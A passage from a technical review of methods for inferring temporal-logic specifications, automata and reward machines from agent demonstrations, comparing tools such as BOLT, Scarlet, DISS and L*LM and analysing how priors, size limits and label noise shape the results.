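The number of formulas still grows exponentially with size, so enumerating them much beyond size 8 is impractical. BOLT, the tool of Bathie and colleagues, therefore stops the full enumeration at size 8 and then combines the stored formulas using only ∧ and ∨. This second stage needs only one bit per trace for each formula, its value at the first position. The task is then to find the smallest combined formula that accepts every positive trace and no negative one, a problem they call Boolean set cover. It is also NP-complete, so BOLT searches approximately. For each size, it keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly. If that fails,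 it splits the positive or the negative traces into two halves, solves each half, and joins the answers. A formula found in this second stage may not be the shortest.

Bathie and colleagues tested BOLT on 15,595 tasks, with 5, 20 or 100 positive and negative traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps. They compared BOLT with Scarlet, the tool of Raha and colleagues, which searches a fragment without U.

| Tool | Tasks solved within 60 seconds | Average time on solved tasks | Size relative to the shortest known formula |
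|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 11,468 | 4.21 s | 1.15 |
| BOLT | 14,374 | 2.05 s | 1.01 |

BOLT was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks. Of the 11,038 tasks that a GPU-based tool by Valizadeh and colleagues could handle, that tool solved 10,948 and BOLT solved 10,259. However, the GPU-based tool does not accept traces of 64 steps or more.

"Solved" means that the tool returned some formula that fits, which need not be the one that generated the traces. Even so, the results differ between ordered and unordered tasks:

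| Formula that generated the traces | Solved by BOLT | Solved by Scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| a U (b U (c …)) | 2,160 of 2,160 | 1,188 of 2,160 |
| a, later b, later c … | 1,182 of 1,256 | 532 of 1,256 |
| a, b, c … in any order | 1,082 of 1,800 | 1,304 of 1,800 |

BOLT fails most often when the order is free, and Scarlet fails most often when it is fixed. The three groups may differ in the number of propositions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of order. But they show that, under a time limit, the choice of tool can favour one kind of task even when formula length favours none.

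### When several formulas tie for shortest

In the example about drying off, ¬yellow U brown and F G ¬brown both fit all five traces. Each has four distinct subformulas, and no shorter formula fits. The labels and a preference for short formulas therefore can't determine whether the task depends on the order of two events, as in the first formula, or only on the last tile, as in the second.

Neider and Gavran's program returns the first solution its solver finds. The enumeration in Bathie and colleagues' paper tries one-place operators before two-place ones at each size, so it would return a formula that means "the last tile is not brown". Neither this order nor the reverse reflects a belief about agents, but swapping the two loops could make the enumeration return ¬yellow U brown instead.

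An example from Raha and colleagues has the same problem. A robot empties office bins into a container. In the positive trace, it crosses four hallway tiles, visits the office, returns to the hallway and then visits the container. In the negative trace, it visits the container first and the office later. Raha and colleagues take the negative trace to mean that the order is fixed, and suggest F(office ∧ F X container). But "hallway U office" also fits, with only three nodes, and doesn't include the container. Scarlet doesn't support U, so it can't return this formula. Even without U, XXXX office ("the fifth tile is the office") also fits and is the same size as F(office ∧ F container).

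Removing duplicates also decides between formulas that have identical tables on the examples but disagree on other traces. The program keeps the one it built first, so the others never appear in its output or in any larger formula. Such matches are rarer when there are more example traces.

When several formulas tie for shortest, an observer can list them all instead of choosing one arbitrarily. With a SAT solver, the observer adds a constraint after each answer to exclude the formula just found, and Neider and Gavran's program supports this. If the results include both ordered and unordered tasks, the examples so far are not enough to determine whether order matters.

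### When every example is positive

With positive traces alone, the shortest formula that fits is always *true*, and removing *true* from the language does not guarantee a useful one. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes two processes that take turns using a shared resource. From one recorded run, the learning tool Flie can return just the proposition "process 0 is at its first instruction". Every run of the program starts there, so more positive traces would not change the answer.

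*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites Gold's 1967 proof that no method can identify arbitrary automata or LTLf formulas exactly from positive examples alone, however many are available.

#### A size limit and the most restrictive formula

Roy and colleagues look for the most restrictive formula instead of the shortest. To avoid overfitting, they also cap the formula's size, as Avellaneda and Petrenko did for automata in 2018. Given positive traces and a limit n, the program searches for a formula of size at most n that accepts all the traces. No other formula within the limit may accept them all and be strictly more restrictive.

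The search for an LTLf formula starts from *true* and repeats three steps:

1. Ask a SAT solver for a formula within the limit that accepts all the positive traces, rejects the negative examples collected so far, and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
2. If the new formula accepts only traces that the current one accepts, make it the current formula.
3. Otherwise, find a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and add it to the negative examples.

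The program stops when step 1 has no solution. (The printed algorithm reverses the two formulas in step 3, but a trace that the new formula already rejects would not rule that formula out.) In tests, this version was about three times as fast on average as one that used only negative examples. The negative examples only guide the search and are not evidence that the agent would avoid those traces.

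This method reverses the preference for the plain goal. Suppose every demonstration picks up a key before it reaches the goal. The formula F(k ∧ F g) has five distinct subformulas, so any limit of five or more allows it. It also fits the demonstrations and is stricter than F g, so the program can't return F g, even after a single demonstration. The result is the same whether the agent made a detour for the key or found it in the only corridor, because the program compares formulas on all conceivable traces, including those that can't occur. The designer must still choose the limit n, which plays the role that λ did. If n is high enough, the program again returns a formula that describes the exact demonstrations.

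Several formulas can also tie under this criterion, because sometimes neither of two formulas is stricter than the other. For example, F(k ∧ F g) and F(d ∧ F g) tie if every demonstration passes a doorway as well as the key. The algorithm of Roy and colleagues returns only one solution.

#### Constraints from the designer

ATLAS, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, lets the user restrict the form of the formula it finds. The user can set conditions on the syntax tree, such as "the formula must mention region R", and goals, such as "use these propositions as often as possible".

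In one of their examples, a robot moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the positive trace, the robot starts in A and stays in B from then on. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X G B, which requires the robot to start in A and then remain in B. The proposition A alone would separate the two traces. Neither formula expresses the intended rule, that the robot must not get stuck in R. Requiring the formula to mention R excludes both.

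For the two processes, Zhang and colleagues ask ATLAS for a formula of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the two critical sections as often as possible. A critical section is code that only one process may run at a time. ATLAS returns G ¬(c₀ ∧ c₁), "the processes are never both in their critical sections". The positive trace is consistent with this rule but was not enough to identify it. Most of the information came from the constraint, which works like a prior that gives zero probability to every formula of another form.

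#### Negative examples

Negative examples counter the collapse because each one rules out every formula that accepts it. In the office example, Raha and colleagues add two negative traces in which the robot visits the office and then the container but crosses a wet area. The earlier formula accepts both traces, so the learner must find a stricter one, such as F(office ∧ F X container) ∧ G ¬wet.

Someone has to supply these traces, and recording failures of medical devices or self-driving cars can mean harming people. A program can also ask a teacher to label traces, or it can guess the labels itself, as the 2021 search procedure by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues does.

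### Errors in the labels

A search for a formula that fits every example treats every label as certain. One wrong label can exclude the true formula and force the program to find a longer one that fits the wrong label too.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses a MaxSAT solver, which separates constraints that must hold from constraints it may break for a penalty. The constraints that encode the formula's structure and meaning remain mandatory, while those that require it to match each trace's label become optional. The program increases the formula size n until it finds a formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction κ of the traces.

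The method was tested on 148 samples with a 15-minute limit per sample, first with correct labels and then with up to 5% of the labels reversed.

| Method | Timeouts, correct labels | Timeouts, up to 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT search | 36 | 124 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 |

The tolerant search saves time by stopping at shorter formulas, even when every label is correct. On such data, the average formula size was 3.76 for the exact search and 2.59 with a tolerance of κ = 0.1. The tolerant search can therefore miss part of the real pattern.

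A fixed error rate in a Bayesian model lets the observer weigh each mistake against an extra node in the formula. The threshold κ doesn't allow this trade-off, because it rules out every formula with too high an error rate, and the rest are compared only by length. Gaglione and colleagues point out that with one positive trace, 99 negative ones and a tolerance of 10%, the formula *false* is a minimal answer, because it is wrong only once. Demonstrations usually have the opposite imbalance. With 19 positive traces, one negative trace and κ = 0.05, *true* is good enough. In their decision-tree method, Gaglione and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the positive and negative traces equal total weight.

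### Errors in the traces

A sensor fault changes the recorded trace instead of its label. The method that Fahim and colleagues published in July 2026 allows for this by considering every version of a trace with at most k altered truth values. The number of versions grows quickly with k. A trace with ten steps and three propositions has 31 versions at k = 1 and 31,931 at k = 4. For each version, a variable records whether the solver uses it, and the formula must give the right label to any version in use. The solver minimises the share of recorded traces for which it uses no version.

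Fahim and colleagues first tested this on an air-conditioning rule, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which turns the AC on one step after a room is hot and occupied. In three of four tests, the learned formula was G(AC → occupied). It reverses the direction of the rule and drops both the temperature and the delay. The fourth formula was longer and no closer. Results on six common patterns were mixed:

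| True formula | Learned formula | Time |
|---|---|---|
| G(b → G a) | G(b → a) | 4.3 s |
| F b → (¬a U b) | ¬a U b | 23.5 s |
| G ¬a | ¬a | 7.1 s |
| (G ¬a) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | (b → a) U a | 5.2 s |
| F a | a | 0.05 s |
| F b → (a U b) | a U b | 30.5 s |

The method didn't recover the true formula in any of the ten tests. Fahim and colleagues judge its formulas closer to the truth than Flie's, which were often a single proposition. Some of the improvement comes from requiring the formula to include certain propositions, a constraint that standard Flie doesn't support. For the air conditioner, the required propositions were AC and occupied, and none of the learned formulas include the temperature.

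Allowing altered traces also gives the program a new way to produce trivial formulas. At k = 1, it may change one truth value in each trace. By changing a at the first position where necessary, it can make every positive trace satisfy the formula "a" and every negative trace violate it, so this one-node formula fits any set of examples under Fahim and colleagues' definition of the problem. Their solver blocks some of these solutions because it can't use a version of a trace that is shared by a positive and a negative example. But its answers of "a" for F a and "¬a" for G ¬a have both lost their temporal operator.

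### What the Occam bound promises

One argument for short formulas doesn't assume that tasks are simple. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, proved that a learner which compresses its examples into a short enough hypothesis will probably predict new examples well. The simplest version of the result concerns a finite list of H hypotheses, fixed before the learner sees any data. Suppose the learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and

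m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε on new examples from the same distribution.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of the H hypotheses has an error rate above ε and still fits all m examples is therefore at most H · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

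Limiting the search to short formulas reduces the number of traces needed because there are fewer candidates. Roy and Huang's language with three propositions has 17.7 million formulas of size 8 or less. For an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the bound requires 394 labelled traces. Raising the size limit by one node multiplies the number of formulas by about 12.8, which adds about 51 traces.

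The bound would be the same for any list of 17.7 million formulas that the designer fixed in advance, even a list of very long ones. It is therefore not evidence that the agent's task is short, or that one way of measuring length is better than another. It also can't be used to choose between formulas that fit. If F g and F(k ∧ F g) both fit, each has an error rate of at most 5%, so they disagree on at most 10% of traces from that distribution. They may disagree far more often in a building where the key is in a different place.

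Demonstrations also violate the bound's main assumption, that the examples are a random sample of labelled behaviour, because the agent chooses its traces to complete the task. An observer could instead treat them as independent draws from the agent's successful runs, all labelled positive. The bound then holds, but the formula *true* has zero error on future successes because it accepts every trace.

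## Searching for the most probable specification

Finding the MAP specification takes more computation than finding the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations. Checking fit only requires evaluating the formula on the recorded traces. Computing a likelihood also requires working out, for every candidate, how an agent with that task would behave in the environment. Researchers limit the number of candidates in different ways, and their shortcuts often add preferences that don't appear in the stated prior.

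### Pruning a list of candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) search a finite list of formulas with the maximum-entropy likelihood and a flat prior. For each candidate, they need the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and its random-satisfaction rate r. The share is easy to compute, but computing r exactly is #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a propositional formula. They therefore designed the search to compute r as rarely as possible.

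The search relies on subset relations between candidates. If two candidates accept the same demonstrations, the stricter one is at least as probable, so the program never needs r for the looser one. It works as follows:

1. Use a SAT solver to find which candidates imply which others. Arrange them in a graph that runs from *false*, which accepts nothing, up to *true*, which accepts everything.
2. Starting at *false*, visit the candidates level by level and count the demonstrations that each one accepts.
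3. Skip a candidate if one directly below it accepts the same number of demonstrations. The candidate below is stricter, so an equal number means that both accept the same ones.
4. Otherwise, compute r and keep the candidate if it has the best score so far.

In the chain "reach yellow and avoid red", "reach yellow", *true*, the program computes r only for the first task if all five demonstrations satisfy it. If one demonstration touches red, four satisfy the first task and all five satisfy the other two, so the program computes r for the first two tasks and skips *true*. With five demonstrations, a chain of any length needs at most six computations.

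The first step doesn't involve the environment, so the same graph can be reused on another grid.

In the experiment with 930 candidates, the robot already had the task "recharge and avoid lava", and an operator gave five demonstrations to convey the rule about water. Each candidate was a possible requirement to add to the known task. The search found the rule in about 95 seconds and computed r for 172 candidates, or 18% of the list. Each computation took 0.4 seconds on average.

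#### The grammar as a prior

The hand-made grammar allowed at most one implication inside a single "historically" or "once". Each side of the implication could be a proposition or its negation, or a pair of these joined by "and" or "since". The grammar includes the rule about water in this form:

H((¬brown S blue) → ¬yellow)

The left side of the implication is true when the robot has touched water and has not dried off since. The formula therefore means "whenever the robot is wet, it is not on a charger".

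The grammar gives this formula the same prior probability as every other candidate. P brown ("visit a drying tile at some point") has two nodes, while the rule about water has eight. A length prior with λ = ln 8 would make P brown 262,144 times as probable as the water rule before any demonstration, but in the experiment the two had equal priors.

The grammar also prevents overfitting, because it is too small to contain a formula that accepts only the five recorded traces. It includes "since", which the rule about water needs. The experiment therefore shows that the search can pick the right formula from a well-chosen list, but the designer supplied much of the answer by writing that list.

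The method doesn't scale to much longer lists, because the first step compares every pair of candidates. For 930 candidates there are about 430,000 pairs. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) estimated that using the method on millions of candidates would require trillions of comparisons and take weeks or months.

### Turning surprising detours into labels

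There are infinitely many DFAs, so a program can't compare them all. In their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues introduce Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), which guesses labels for traces that the agent did not produce and then looks for a small DFA that fits those labels. This reduces the search to a series of problems that existing SAT-based programs can solve.

DISS looks for a DFA with low energy, where

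energy = size + θ · surprise.

As before, size is measured in bits and surprise is the negative natural log-likelihood, here under the maximum causal entropy model. The DFA with the lowest energy is the MAP specification.

#### How a detour becomes a negative example

The robot slips into the water and detours to a drying tile. This detour is surprising if the current candidate specification is "reach yellow, avoid red", because the direct route to a charger would count as a success.

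DISS finds such points by comparing the action the agent took with the routes it did not take. Suppose the action has value 8 under the current candidate, and the routes that leave the demonstration at this point have a combined value of 9. Under the model, the observed action then has probability 1 / (1 + e), about 0.27, and a surprise of 1.31. If the other routes had a combined value of only 4, the probability would rise to 0.98 and the surprise would fall to 0.02.

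These values depend on the task, so a program changes them indirectly, by changing the task so that fewer of the other routes count as successes. DISS therefore samples a successful path that leaves the demonstration at this point, such as blue followed by yellow, and labels it negative. The next candidate must reject that path.

Conversely, if the agent's action looks too risky because a slip would lead to failure, DISS can label a path that follows such a slip as positive.

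To choose where to make the correction, DISS computes the derivative of the surprise with respect to the value of leaving the demonstrations at each point. A positive derivative calls for a negative label, and a negative derivative calls for a positive label. Points with large derivatives should be chosen more often. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would favour the points with the smallest derivatives, presumably by mistake.)

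Redundant actions can cause errors in this procedure. If two actions have the same effect and the agent takes one, the other looks like an alternative the agent rejected, so DISS may label a path negative even though it is equivalent to the demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

#### The annealing loop

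The guessed labels can be wrong, so DISS has to be able to abandon them. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts worse candidates early on and rarely does so later. Annealing resembles the Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling that Shah and colleagues use for formulas, but it looks for the peak of the posterior instead of its overall shape. Each round has four steps:

1. List the 20 smallest DFAs that fit the current labels, and pick one at random, with smaller DFAs more probable. There are no labels at the start.
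2. Compute how an agent with that task would behave, and from this the surprise and the energy.
3. Accept the DFA if its energy is lower than the current one's. If its energy is higher by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the temperature.
4. If the DFA was accepted, guess one more label. A new label replaces an earlier one that contradicts it.

The temperature falls from about 100 to 1 over 100 rounds. A DFA with an energy 10 units higher than the current one has a 90% chance of being accepted at the start and a 1 in 22,000 chance at the end. Every ten rounds, the program returns to the labels that produced one of the best DFAs found so far.

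A DFA's size is part of the energy, and it also determines whether the program considers that DFA. The program can reach a large DFA only after it has guessed enough labels to rule out most of the smaller ones.

### What θ does

The weight θ sets how much the demonstrations count. The surprise of several demonstrations is the sum of their individual surprises, so doubling θ has the same effect as counting every demonstration twice.

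Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set θ to 1 in both experiments and give no reason for this value. They measure size in bits and surprise in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so giving the two equal weight in bits would require a θ of 1.44. Setting θ to 1 therefore makes the preference for small automata stronger than it would be in a plain sum of description lengths.

The difference matters because each added transition takes several bits (7 in the simple code used earlier for the rule about water). The table shows how much more probable the demonstrations must become to justify one more transition.

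| θ | Required improvement in likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 million to 1 |
| 1 | 1,097 to 1 |
| 1.44 | 128 to 1 |
| 2 | 33 to 1 |

With only one or two demonstrations, a rule that requires memory can win at one of these values and lose at another.

### Two experiments on one grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the eight-by-eight recharging gridworld. In the first experiment, the program received two complete demonstrations and could return any DFA over the four colours. One demonstration went directly to a charger, and the other slipped into water, dried off and then recharged. In the second, the program received only the beginning of the run with the slip and searched only DFAs that require recharging and avoiding lava.

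The experiments compared DISS with two alternatives. One listed DFAs from smallest to largest. Because it had no other guidance, it could be restricted to DFAs that accept the demonstrations. The other was a version of DISS that chose at random where to deviate from the demonstrations.

DISS found more probable DFAs in fewer rounds than either alternative. It needed fewer than six rounds in the second experiment. In the first, the energy dropped sharply at around round 15, when the program discovered that touching lava means permanent failure. The run times were:

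| Experiment | DISS | DISS with random choice of points | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations, any DFA | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One partial demonstration, known requirements | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Most of this time went into computing an agent's behaviour for each new DFA. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to compare rounds because DISS often returns to DFAs it has already scored, which makes its rounds require less computation. Both experiments use the same grid and the same underlying task, so they don't show how well the method works on other tasks.

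#### Preferences outside the energy

Two preferences appear in neither term of the energy. Before passing a labelled trace to the DFA learner, the program removes all white tiles and then merges repeated colours. The trace

white, blue, blue, white, blue, brown, yellow

becomes blue, brown, yellow. A robot that left the water and went back in appears to have entered it once.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added these steps because the version with random points needed them to work well. The steps discourage tasks that count visits or depend on time, such as "stay on the charger for two steps" or "be on brown at the second step". They leave only the order in which the robot reached different colours in each trace, and the rule about water depends on that order.

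The encoding also favours tasks in which most events are irrelevant, because a colour that never changes the memory state costs nothing.

#### Where the result differed from the task

In both experiments, the best DFA included the rule that the robot must dry off between water and charger. But both DFAs differed from the true one, mainly in which continuations they accept after the robot visits one particular kind of tile. Because of the layout and the 15-step limit, that visit effectively ended the run, so the demonstrations contained almost no information about what should happen next. Many of the competing DFAs had exactly the same energy.

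### Adding a language model

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply some of the labels. The user describes the task in words. The program finds the two smallest DFAs that fit the labels so far, picks a sequence of colours that only one of them accepts, and queries the language model on whether that sequence is acceptable. It adds a "yes" or "no" answer to the labels and ignores "unsure".

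The language model doesn't write the automaton itself. In early trials, it produced seemingly random structures when asked for a complete DFA. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so this finding may no longer hold.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on the same gridworld with two demonstrations, allowing between 0 and 32 questions per round. With no questions, the method is plain DISS, and it did not find a DFA as probable as the true one before the runs ended. So although DISS beat its two alternatives in the earlier result, it could still stop well short of the most probable specification.

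With more questions, the energy fell further. Many runs found the true DFA, and others found one almost indistinguishable from it on that grid. The demonstrations were still necessary, since even when the description contained all three rules, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good DFA. When the description omitted the rule about water, this version did nearly as well, apparently because the demonstrations supplied the missing rule.

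Letting the model answer "unsure" also improved the results. Without that option, the model often reasoned that the description didn't settle the question and then gave an answer anyway. Such an answer does more damage than a mistaken prior, because the program treats each label as certain and rejects every DFA that contradicts it.

The language model is therefore a second source of prior information, based on a description and general knowledge instead of length. The preference for small DFAs remains, but in this version its weight depends on how large the user expects the automaton to be, so the user's guess about the task's complexity directly affects the result.

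### Inferring a reward machine

Topper and colleagues infer a reward machine that reads labels such as "coffee" or "office" and can reward some successes more than others. The designer fixes the number of memory states and the set of possible rewards in advance.

To score a machine, the program computes the long-term value Q of every action in the product of the machine and the environment. It then assumes the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where α is the agent's rationality. Topper and colleagues set α to 50, so an action whose Q is 0.1 higher than another's is 148 times as probable.

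#### A prior for transitions that do nothing

They first tried a uniform prior but found it useful to favour simple transitions. Under the revised prior, each transition leaves the memory state unchanged with probability 3/5 and gives no reward with probability 3/4. The prior divides the remaining probability equally among the other memory states in the first case and the other rewards in the second.

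With three memory states, a self-loop has probability 3/5 and a transition to each of the other two states has probability 1/5, so replacing a self-loop with one of these transitions divides the prior by 3. The encoding in DISS also treats self-loops as the default, but its penalty is much larger. At θ = 1, a 7-bit transition in DISS would divide the prior by 1,097.

The prior doesn't penalise additional memory states, since every candidate has the same number. It only affects how the machine uses them.

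#### When the data drown the prior

If α is too low, machines that fit the data poorly can look more plausible than the true one. If it is too high, even similar machines have such different likelihoods that the prior stops mattering.

Suppose the demonstrations contain 25,000 actions, and machine A makes each of them 1% more probable than machine B does. The likelihood ratio is 1.01²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸ to one in favour of A. If B has one more self-loop than A, its prior probability is only three times A's.

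Large likelihood ratios also trap the search, because it almost never accepts a slightly worse machine. Ordinary simulated annealing deals with this by raising the whole posterior ratio to the power 1/T, which also weakens the prior. At T = 200, the prior's ratio of three to one shrinks to 1.006 to one.

Topper and colleagues therefore apply the temperature only to the likelihood:

score = likelihood^(1/T) · prior.

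At T = 200, the likelihood ratio in the example falls to 3.5 to 1 while the prior ratio stays at 3 to 1, so A is still more probable, but only slightly.

The program uses this score, at the lowest temperature in the schedule, to choose its final answer, so tempering affects which machine it picks as well as how the search moves. Tempering has the same effect as setting θ to 1/T in DISS, or as counting each action as 1/T of an action. With T = 200, the 25,000 actions count as 125. Getting the same ranking with the full likelihood would require raising the prior to the power 200, which would turn prior odds of three to one into about 10⁹⁵ to one.

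Topper and colleagues recommend choosing α and T together so that similar machines usually don't differ by orders of magnitude. This keeps the prior useful, but it means the designer adjusts the strength of the evidence until the prior can influence the result.

#### Three gridworlds

They tested the method on the recharging gridworld, on an office where the agent must deliver coffee without stepping on decorations, and on a version of the office with two coffee machines, where strong coffee earns a reward of 2 and weak coffee earns 1. For each task they ran the search three times and kept the inferred machine with the highest score. They then computed a policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned.

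| | Recharging | Coffee | Two kinds of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory states | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 100 runs of 100 steps | 300 runs of 100 steps |
| Final temperature T | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Actions after tempering | 125 | 33 | 600 |
| Average reward, expert | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Average reward, learner | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner could earn more than the expert because the expert's behaviour included random mistakes, while the learner fully optimised the inferred rewards.

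High reward did not always mean the program had found the right task. In the coffee task, the inferred machine was exactly correct. In the task with two kinds of coffee, it had one error. If the agent stepped on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the machine treated the agent as carrying weak coffee instead of ending the task. This error didn't affect the best policy.

In the recharging task, the program missed the rule about water, even though the learner earned the maximum reward. The expert rarely got wet, and the best route had no water. The lattice search had recovered the same rule from five demonstrations that an operator gave to convey it. A thousand demonstrations that almost never go through water can be less informative about this rule than a handful that do. Tempering weakened the evidence further, since 200 actions after touching water counted as only one.

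### Who decides how much memory the task needs

In each test, Topper and colleagues set the number of memory states to the number in the true machine. An observer of a real agent wouldn't know this number, and the choice largely determines whether the inferred task is state-based.

With one memory state, the reward can depend only on the current label, so the program cannot infer a task that depends on earlier events, whatever the demonstrations. With three memory states, the program can still represent a reward that depends only on the current label. But Topper and colleagues require every memory state to be reachable, so the machine needs three copies of the same state and at least two transitions between them. Each of those transitions divides the prior by 3, even though the extra states don't affect the reward.

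Zhou and Li fix even more in advance by having a person draw the whole machine, so that their method infers only the reward values. Topper and colleagues suggest, as future work, a form of Monte Carlo sampling that can add or remove memory states during the search. Researchers have also defined priors over automata for modelling sequences, but Murjani and Patel (2026) point out in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that these priors don't account for actions or for the policy that produced the data.

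#### Letting behaviour set the number

Shehab and colleagues (2025) infer the number of memory states from the agent's policy. If the agent is in the same place after two different histories but chooses its actions with different probabilities, the histories must have led to different memory states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a SAT solver. The program starts with one memory state and adds more until the solver can satisfy all the constraints.

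The choice between state-based and history-dependent tasks therefore depends directly on the data. The program returns a machine with one memory state only if the agent's choices in each place never depend on what happened before. Otherwise it adds only as much memory as the constraints require.

The method needs an upper bound on the number of memory states and the agent's exact policy for all histories up to a certain length. Histories are long enough if their length is the number of environment states times the square of the bound. For a 16-tile grid and a bound of four, this is 256 steps. Far shorter histories can be enough. In a task where the agent patrols four rooms in order, histories of six steps identified the true machine, apart from the names of its memory states. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the length to nine steps.

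The smallest machine that fits a policy can differ from the true one. In a block-stacking task, the agent had to build two arrangements in order without passing through a forbidden one. After success or failure, its actions could no longer change its reward, so it acted at random. With a bound of four memory states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the policy. With a bound of three, the program found a machine that fitted the policy with one memory state fewer than the true one.

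In the follow-up by Shehab and colleagues, published in April 2026, the program receives only sequences of grid cells and must infer which cells count as the same kind of place. In a warehouse task, the agent repeatedly picks up and drops off items while avoiding a danger zone. Given the policy for histories of up to nine steps, the program recovered the true machine and correctly grouped the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. The 12 solutions differed only in naming.

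Both methods assume that the observer knows the policy, not just a sample of the agent's behaviour. If the observer estimates the policy from a finite number of runs, two histories will almost always show slightly different action frequencies, even when the agent treats them the same. A program that treated every difference as real would keep adding memory states to explain noise.

Murjani and Patel face the same problem when they test whether two models of an environment predict the same data. They replace exact equality with a tolerance and show that a suitable tolerance exists if the estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference. For memory states, the designer would again have to choose the tolerance, which would favour state-based tasks if it were high and tasks that depend on history if it were low.

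## When the prior decides the answer

The simplest way to see what a prior contributes is to change it and keep the demonstrations the same. Shah and colleagues did this with a simulated agent and with people setting a dinner table. The specifications they inferred changed with the prior, but the priors as printed can't explain all of the changes.

### Same demonstrations, different priors

In the simulations, an agent moves in a plane among five threats and several points of interest. The threats change position between demonstrations, and the agent need not visit a point too close to a threat. Shah and colleagues score an inferred formula by dividing the number of clauses it shares with the true formula by the number that appear in either, so identical formulas score 1.

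In the first scenario, the agent visits four points in a fixed order. The true formula has 15 clauses: five about threats, four about visits and six about order. Clause counting did better here than the fixed error rate, which left much of the probability on simple, uninformative formulas. Both likelihoods used the single-chain prior.

Under the fixed error rate, the nine threat and visit clauses keep their prior probabilities, but this barely lowers the score. The single-chain prior puts all six order clauses into every formula and includes each of the other nine with probability 0.8. Once the demonstrations have determined the order, the average score is therefore (6 + 0.8 · 9) / 15 = 0.88, even if the observer has learned nothing else.

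Shah and colleagues then kept clause counting and compared two other priors. With few demonstrations, the forest prior gave formulas closer to the true formula than the sets-of-chains prior did. With more, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact formula, but the forest prior still missed some of the correct orders with 30 demonstrations.

Both parts of this result conflict with the printed priors. A complete order of four points has a prior probability of about 0.014 under sets of chains and 0.000006 under the forest program, so the forest prior should do much worse with few demonstrations. By 30 demonstrations, the difference should no longer matter. Each demonstration halves the relative likelihood of a formula that omits one correct order, so 30 of them divide it by about a billion. The complete order should then be more than 6,000 times as probable as all the formulas that omit an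 order combined.

The random search is a more likely cause. The sampler draws 10,000 formulas by randomly changing the current one. At 30 demonstrations, a change that drops one correct ordering constraint usually lowers the posterior probability so much that the sampler rarely accepts it, even if it is a necessary step towards a better formula. A prior written as a program also determines which formulas a single change can reach. Two priors can therefore give different answers after a finite search even when their exact posteriors agree.

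The other two scenarios each have five points. One requires an order for only three of them, and the other requires no order. With ten or more demonstrations, both priors placed the true formula among the five most probable, and in the scenario with no required order, both ranked it first. The forest prior's posterior contained more false orders than the other prior's.

A learner can easily infer a false ordering constraint from a few demonstrations. With five points, there are 20 possible constraints of the form "this point before that one". If the agent visits all five in random order, each constraint holds in all n demonstrations by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On average, 2.5 false constraints fit the first three demonstrations, but only 0.02 fit the first ten.

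Changing the prior made less difference when the data included labelled failures. In 24 simulated air-combat exercises, an expert judged whether the pilots had met each of three objectives. Formulas inferred with the two priors predicted these judgements equally well for two objectives, and for the third their F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) were 0.712 and 0.676. Even with the labels, the most probable formula for the objective of losing at most 25% of friendly aircraft included an irrelevant clause requiring the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because they often did so in missions that met the objective.

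### Fork before spoon

In the dinner-table experiment, six people gave 71 demonstrations with eight pieces of tableware. The true task requires them to place every piece the menu calls for, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. The forest prior produced the false order "fork before spoon", despite four violations of that order.

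The penalty ε determines whether four violations should have been enough to remove this clause. Shah and colleagues set ε to 4 · ln 2 times the largest possible number of clauses, which is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 here, so ε is about 103. This gives the intended penalty if ε is a negative logarithm, but in the printed likelihood function, ε is used as a likelihood value.

The two readings give opposite answers. The true formula has 12 clauses, so each demonstration contributes 2¹² to its likelihood. The formula with the false order has 13. Each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy it contributes 2¹³, and each of the four that violate it contributes either e⁻¹⁰³ (about 2⁻¹⁴⁸) or 103, depending on the reading.

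| Reading of ε | Likelihood ratio after 71 demonstrations | Violations the false order can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative logarithm | 2⁵⁷³ to one against the false order | 0 |
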